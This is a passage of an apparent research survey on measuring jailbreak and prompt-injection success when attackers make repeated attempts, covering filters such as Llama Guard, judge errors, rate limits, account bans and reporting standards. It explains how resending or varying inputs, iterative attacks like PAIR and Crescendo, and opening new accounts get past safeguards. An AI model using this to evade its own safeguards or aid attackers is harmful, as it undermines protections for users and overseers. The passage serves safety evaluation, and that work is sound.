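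The same study shows that a block rate per attempt can be misleading. With SAGE on Gemma-2-9B, 99.8% of single attempts failed, but 12 of the 100 requests got a harmful answer within 100 attempts. With Llama Guard 3 as a separate filter, 95.6% of attempts failed and 10 requests got a harmful answer. The gap of two requests is too small to rank the defences, even though single attempts succeeded almost 20 times as often against Llama Guard 3.

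The distribution of successes across requests explains this. SAGE allowed about 23 harmful answers, spread over 12 requests. The set-up with Llama Guard allowed about 444, but they were concentrated on ten requests. If those 444 had been spread evenly, about 99 of the 100 requests would have received at least one harmful answer.

A fixed check removes much of the benefit of resending the same input, but changing the input can still help an attacker because the verdict is fixed only for a given input. On Llama-3.1-8B, when the input stayed the same, Llama Guard passed ten requests on all 100 attempts, 86 on none and four on some. Thirteen requests ended in a harmful answer, compared with 57 when the input varied between attempts.

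Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the check separate from the answer and running it without random sampling. They didn't measure how much computing or delay this adds, or how often it leads to refusals of harmless requests. They also suggest combining a self-check with a separate filter, since the two failed on different kinds of attack, but they haven't tested the combination.

This also affects how to read the figures for commercial safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one of a hundred attempts would get past the classifier 63% of the time. If instead the same 1% of inputs always passed, resending a blocked input would never work. The published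 rate is compatible with both cases, and an input that passes the classifier may still not produce a harmful answer.

### Success by number of attempts on current models

The most detailed recent figures by number of attempts are for prompt injection, not direct harmful requests. They show how repetition affects 2026 models, but the rates don't carry over to jailbreaks because the attacker is usually a third party trying to make the model act against its user. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. The last column shows what 15 independent attempts would achieve if every test case were equally hard.

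| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The success rate after 15 attempts was lower than the figure in the last column in all three comparisons, as one would expect if some cases are much harder than others. But it was six to eleven times the rate for one attempt. Fifteen attempts on Opus 5 succeeded less often than one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol.

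Longer searches have done better, at least on slightly older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. These rates come from a different test than the Opus 5 results, one that used very strong attacks, so the difference between the two models' rates doesn't measure progress directly.

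Published comparisons show that safeguards such as extra filters can help a lot, but not equally in every setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, it was 0% after 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

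The filters made a much larger difference for Opus 4.8 in a web browser, where they cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. A per-attempt rate doesn't show how many scenarios an attacker could break by trying repeatedly.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, this attack could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

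For direct harmful requests, recent evidence consists mostly of totals. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many as Fable 5, although the researchers used half as many families of attack on it. These totals don't show how success changes with the number of attempts, but they are a reason not to assume that each new version is harder to jailbreak than the last.

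Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. It has set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block more than strictly necessary while it works on their false positives. This should lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

### The severity threshold

A search can succeed by the judge's standard without producing anything that helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues regraded the harmful answers from their main experiment on a three-level scale. The lowest level was for answers with structure but no substance, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task. The middle level was for partly concrete answers that lacked the details needed to use them. The top level required operationally useful details, such as specific quantities or a concrete procedure.

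| Target model, protected by SAGE | Requests with any harmful answer, of 100 | Requests with an operationally useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, over half of the answers counted as successes were at the lowest level, and only 12% were at the top. Counting only top-level answers cut the success rate per attempt from 4.7% to about 0.6%, a factor of eight, but it cut the number of requests with at least one success by less than a factor of three. Most of the 24 requests that still succeeded probably also produced weaker answers, and the search continued until it found a better one.

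The threshold therefore limits what a search achieves at a given N, but more attempts may recover some of the loss. More attempts won't help if the model doesn't know the answer, or if the form of the attack always makes the model's answers worse, as some jailbreaks did in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues.

The mix of levels was similar with and without SAGE on the three models that produced enough successes to compare, so SAGE seems to have made harmful answers rarer without making the remaining ones less useful. GPT-5 mini assigned all these grades and also judged the original answers. It graded how specific an answer was, not whether the details were right. The true number of requests with usable answers could be lower than 24, or higher if the judge missed harmful answers among the originals.

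### Prices, rate limits and bans

A provider can also use prices, rate limits and account bans to reduce the number of attempts, N. These measures don't change the chance of success per attempt, p.

Price is a weak limit for someone with a single request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt with 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost about two cents, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $216, plus the cost of the judge. Short refusals would lower the cost, and long reasoning would raise it. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, so the same budget now buys 25% more attempts. Under a power law with b = 0.3, those extra attempts cut the share of unanswered requests by only about 6%.

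Hard limits have more effect because attackers can't simply pay to exceed them. If a request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts are practically certain to succeed. If the provider closes the account after 100, the chance of success is under 10%. A rate limit of 100 attempts a day would still allow the search, but it would stretch 10,000 attempts over more than three months and give the provider time to notice.

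A best-of-N search should be fairly easy to notice, since it consists of thousands of versions of the same request, nearly all of them refused. A filter that looks at one attempt at a time can't see this pattern, but a system that monitors the whole account can. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each one the provider detects the search and closes the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

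$$P(\text{success before ban}) = \frac{p}{p + d - pd} \approx \frac{p}{p+d}$$

With p at one in 1,000 and d at 1%, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being detected, however many attempts were planned. Detection that misses 99 attempts in 100 does little to stop a single attempt, but it ends most long searches early. It also has to avoid flagging harmless accounts, some of which send many near-identical requests for good reasons, such as automated testing.

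Such limits depend on how easily a banned user can return. If new accounts are free, a person can get past a cap of 100 attempts per account by opening more accounts. Vetting makes accounts harder to replace, so a user who loses access can't regain it in a few minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while direct access to Mythos is restricted to vetted people and organisations.

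Limits on N do little against attacks that rarely need many attempts. A cap of 100 attempts would have stopped about half of the successful searches on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 study, but hardly any by ReNeLLM, which needed about four attempts on average in He and colleagues' comparison. The published curves don't show how many searches a provider would interrupt in practice, because they plot success against attempts the researchers could complete. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, without an account that a provider could close, so the main limit on N is the cost of computing.

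## How should success under repeated attempts be measured and reported?

The most informative safety test makes the same number of attempts at every request, stores and judges every answer, and has people check the flagged ones. Many published tests instead stop at the first flagged answer, which takes fewer attempts but loses information that can't be recovered later.

### Estimating ASR@N from stored attempts

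Suppose an evaluator has stored M attempts at a request, and k of them succeeded. To estimate the chance that N attempts include at least one success, imagine picking N of the stored attempts at random. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N attempts out of M, and C(M − k, N) of them miss every success. The chance of picking at least one success is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

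If 2 of 100 stored attempts succeeded, the estimate for ten attempts is

$$1-\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1-\frac{90\times 89}{100\times 99}\approx 19\%$$

The average over all requests is the estimate of ASR@N. The same stored attempts give the whole curve, from one attempt up to M.

Schaeffer and colleagues credit this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A more obvious method uses the observed share of successes as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the example this gives 18%, which is close, but the method gets worse as N approaches M. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. With 100 stored attempts, the obvious method gives 47% on average.

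The exact estimator works only up to N = M, the number of stored attempts. For larger N, an evaluator needs a forecast. The estimator is also very noisy when N is close to M. With 100 stored attempts and N = 100, the estimate for a single request is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% if none did. Storing several times N attempts reduces the noise.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula always holds for the stored attempts but describes an attacker's chances only if those attempts differed, so they count distinct answers. The formula also doesn't apply to the steps of an iterative attack, since each step depends on the previous ones. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole multi-step attack as one trial. An evaluator who runs PAIR ten times on a request, with up to 90 attempts per run, therefore has M = 10, not 900.

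### Searches that stopped early

A search that stops at its first success always has k = 1, however easy the request or lucky the search. If it stops at attempt T, the formula estimates the chance of success within N attempts as N/T for any N below T, which is too high on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 9.6% of the time, but applying the formula to stopped searches would give an average estimate of about 27%.

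Counting the requests on which the search succeeded by attempt N avoids the problem. Their share of all requests is an unbiased estimate of ASR@N for every N up to the limit, though it is noisier than an estimate from full records because each request contributes only one search.

Hughes and colleagues drew their curves by reshuffling the records of stopped searches. If the procedure worked as they describe it, their success rates are too high at every point except the last, where reshuffling changes nothing. The slope of the curve determines the size of the error. For GPT-4o, a plain count of successes would give about 39% after 100 attempts instead of the published 49%, while the published 89% after 10,000 attempts is already a plain count.

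Reshuffling also treats every request that never succeeded as impossible. Hughes and colleagues tried to fix this by giving those requests small chances of success, which they had to assume because a run of failures isn't enough to determine the right value. This reduced the error of their text forecast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, but their image forecast for the same model was 32 points too high.

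Nguyen and colleagues note that stopping the search at the first flagged success also limits later re-judging. If the search judge wrongly flags attempt 40, a stricter judge can reject that answer but can't score attempt 41, because it was never made. If every planned attempt is run and recorded, anyone can apply a new judge or a different threshold without attacking the model again.

### Uncertainty over attempts and over requests

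A measured success rate depends partly on luck, since the same attack on the same requests would give different results a second time, and partly on which requests are in the test set. More attempts per request reduce only the uncertainty due to luck. In a simulation with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues estimated the spread of difficulty about as precisely from 50 attempts per request as from 1,000. The remaining uncertainty came mostly from the choice of requests, and only a larger test set can reduce it.

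If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests randomly sampled from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the group's success rate is about 50% to 69%. Making more attempts on the same requests does not narrow this interval.

The error bars in the 2024 best-of-N study cover only uncertainty over attempts, because they come from reshuffling the records of the same 159 requests. After 10,000 attempts, every reshuffle gives the same total and the error bar disappears. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% success rate, an interval that accounts for the choice of requests would run from 71% to 84%.

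The opposite mistake is to count repeated runs of one request as if they were different requests. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals this way, treating five runs of each request as five separate trials. If the five runs of a request tend to end the same way, the interval can be less than half as wide as it should be.

Zhang and colleagues allow for both kinds of uncertainty. They draw a new set of requests at random from the originals, allowing repeats, then do the same with the attempts at each request, and recalculate the success rate. They repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, where 67 of 100 requests got a harmful answer, the interval was 51% to 70%. It extends much further below 67% than above it, probably because a request with a single success in 100 attempts loses that success in about 37%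 of the redraws. For operationally useful answers, which 24 requests got, the interval was 13 to 28 requests.

Comparing attacks takes less data if the evaluator publishes the result for each request. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and another on 52. The confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap heavily. But if the first attack succeeded on the same 52 requests as the second, plus eight more, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If two equally good attacks had different results on eight requests, one of them would succeed on all eight less than 1% of the time.

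None of these intervals accounts for the difference between a benchmark and real attackers' requests, because the benchmark is not a random sample of those requests.

### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends correcting for false flags by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 in Gao's test, so a reported 60% becomes about 50%.

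The correction is reasonable for a test with one attempt per request and a similar mix of answers. It fails when an evaluator applies precision measured on ordinary answers to a long search. Gao's figures imply that 45% of the 596 test answers were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If only 1% of the answers in a search are harmful and the classifier makes errors at the same rates, its precision is 6% and the corrected success rate is under 4%. Most answers in a search are plain refusals, so the classifier would probably make fewer false flags. With a tenth as many, its precision would be 38% and the corrected rate 23%. A reported 60% could become 50%, 23% or 4%, depending on the classifier's precision on the search's answers, which the test on ordinary answers didn't measure. Gao does advise measuring the judge on the same data as the attack.

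Precision measured on the right search can still mislead if it is calculated per answer, because ASR is calculated per request. For example, a test of 100 requests might store every attempt. Twenty requests each produce 50 correctly flagged answers, and another 40 each produce one falsely flagged answer, so the reported success rate is 60%. Of the 1,040 flagged answers, 96% are correctly flagged. Multiplying the reported rate by this precision gives 58%, but the attack succeeded on only 20% of requests.

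The correction can also understate the success rate. If 60 requests each get one genuine flag and nine false ones, precision per answer is 10% and the correction gives 6%, although all 60 successes are real. The correction should use precision per request, which is the share of flagged requests with at least one genuine answer. That share is 33% in the first case and 100% in the second.

When a search stops at its first flag, the two kinds of precision are the same. The evaluator must still measure precision on first flags from searches run with the full budget, because false flags are more common late in a search. Even then, the corrected rate leaves out successes that the search would have found by continuing past a false flag.

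Multiplying by precision also doesn't correct for successes the judge misses, as Gao acknowledges. If a model gave harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, a judge that missed the same share of them as Qwen2.5-3B did would give a success rate of about 4%, and the correction would lower it slightly, further from the true 60%.

### Better ways to score the results

Scoring the results with a different judge from the one that guided the search removes some errors specific to the search judge. It works poorly if the two judges share errors, and it can change the definition of success as well as the error rate. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a list of refusal phrases, 94 according to a trained classifier, and 4 according to a model using StrongREJECT's criteria. A separate scoring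 model had chosen the answers given to the classifier. On one target model, 31 of the 50 answers it chose merely translated the request back into English.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to run the scoring judge on every answer or only on those the search judge flagged. Scoring every answer can recover successes the search judge missed, but it gives the scoring judge many more chances to make a mistake. For the reported success rate, it is usually better to score only the flagged answers and use a separate sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many successes were missed.

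Human review of the flagged answers is the strongest remedy, and it is practical because few answers are flagged. It also measures the judge's precision on the test itself. But it can't find successes the judge missed, and reading a sample of unflagged answers only partly fills that gap. If people read 300 unflagged answers and find none harmful, the share of harmful ones could still be about 1%. In a test with 100 requests and 10,000 attempts each, that would be about 10,000 harmful answers.

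Reviewers can also disagree or make mistakes. In Gao's check of 80 answers, two people agreed on 75. In two of the other five, a refusal sentence added to the start of the answer misled one of them, as it also misleads automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* required outside labellers to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers agreed with them on 95% of the 90 assignments the researchers reviewed. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting whether reviewers knew which attack or model had produced an answer.

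Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This works well with human review, because reviewers can find a real success even if the first flag was false. Without review, extra flags help only if the evaluator requires a minimum number of them before counting a success. For example, if a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, 1,000 attempts at a request that never succeeds will produce at least one flag 63% of the time but at least three only 8% of the time. But requiring three flags also cuts the chance of reporting a success from 85% to 30% for a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The minimum would also have to rise with the number of attempts, because after 10,000 attempts the request that never succeeds will almost always have at least three flags.

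Another option is to use only requests that judges handle well. Schwinn and colleagues ranked their 100 HarmBench requests by how often four judges agreed with people, and kept the 41 with the highest agreement as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy on flagged answers rose to 70%, from either 57% (in the paper's text) or 53% (in a figure caption).

ReliableBench makes comparisons between attacks less noisy, but a judge that is wrong three times in ten still needs checking. The improvement may also be smaller with new judges or new answers, because some requests probably made the top 41 by luck. With only 41 requests, a success rate around 60% is uncertain by roughly 15 points either way. The selected requests also tend to involve harms that are easy to recognise, so a model that does well on ReliableBench could still do badly on subtler requests. The benchmark is therefore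 better for comparing attacks than for estimating a model's overall risk.

Monteuuis and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires repeated verdicts to all agree. Across their tests, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The rule removes flags that the judge doesn't repeat consistently, but not errors that it makes every time.

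Requiring unanimity also discards real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time, it does so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Crescendo is an attack that leads the target model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. Its success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. Without human labels, the experiment can't show which figure is closer to the truth. A majority vote would reduce the randomness while discarding fewer real successes.

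The researchers also apply the rule to the attack itself, accepting an input only if it works several times in a row. This measures how reliable a particular jailbreak is, which matters to someone who wants to reuse or share it, whereas ASR@N requires only one success. An input that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries but almost no chance of working all ten times.

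### What a report should state

A success rate at a single N can give the wrong ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32% when rewriting could collect up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception got one. When both could collect up to five, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The lower limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

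Monteuuis and colleagues consider the target model's temperature a secondary detail, because changing it moved success rates by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. The temperature still belongs in a report, because resending a fixed input at temperature 0 produces essentially the same response each time.

A report on repeated attempts should therefore state:

- N, the most attempts allowed per request, and whether the search stopped at its first flag. For an iterative attack, this includes the number of separate runs and the length of each.
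- How the attempts differed, including changes to the input, the target model's temperature and the number of distinct answers.
- The search judge and the scoring judge, with the model, instructions, threshold and temperature of each, and which answers each one saw.
- Both judges' errors, measured against human labels on flagged and unflagged answers from the same attack at that N.
- The severity threshold, meaning the least harmful answer that counts as a success.
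- The whole curve from one attempt to N, with its uncertainty over requests, next to the curve for the unaltered request sent equally often.
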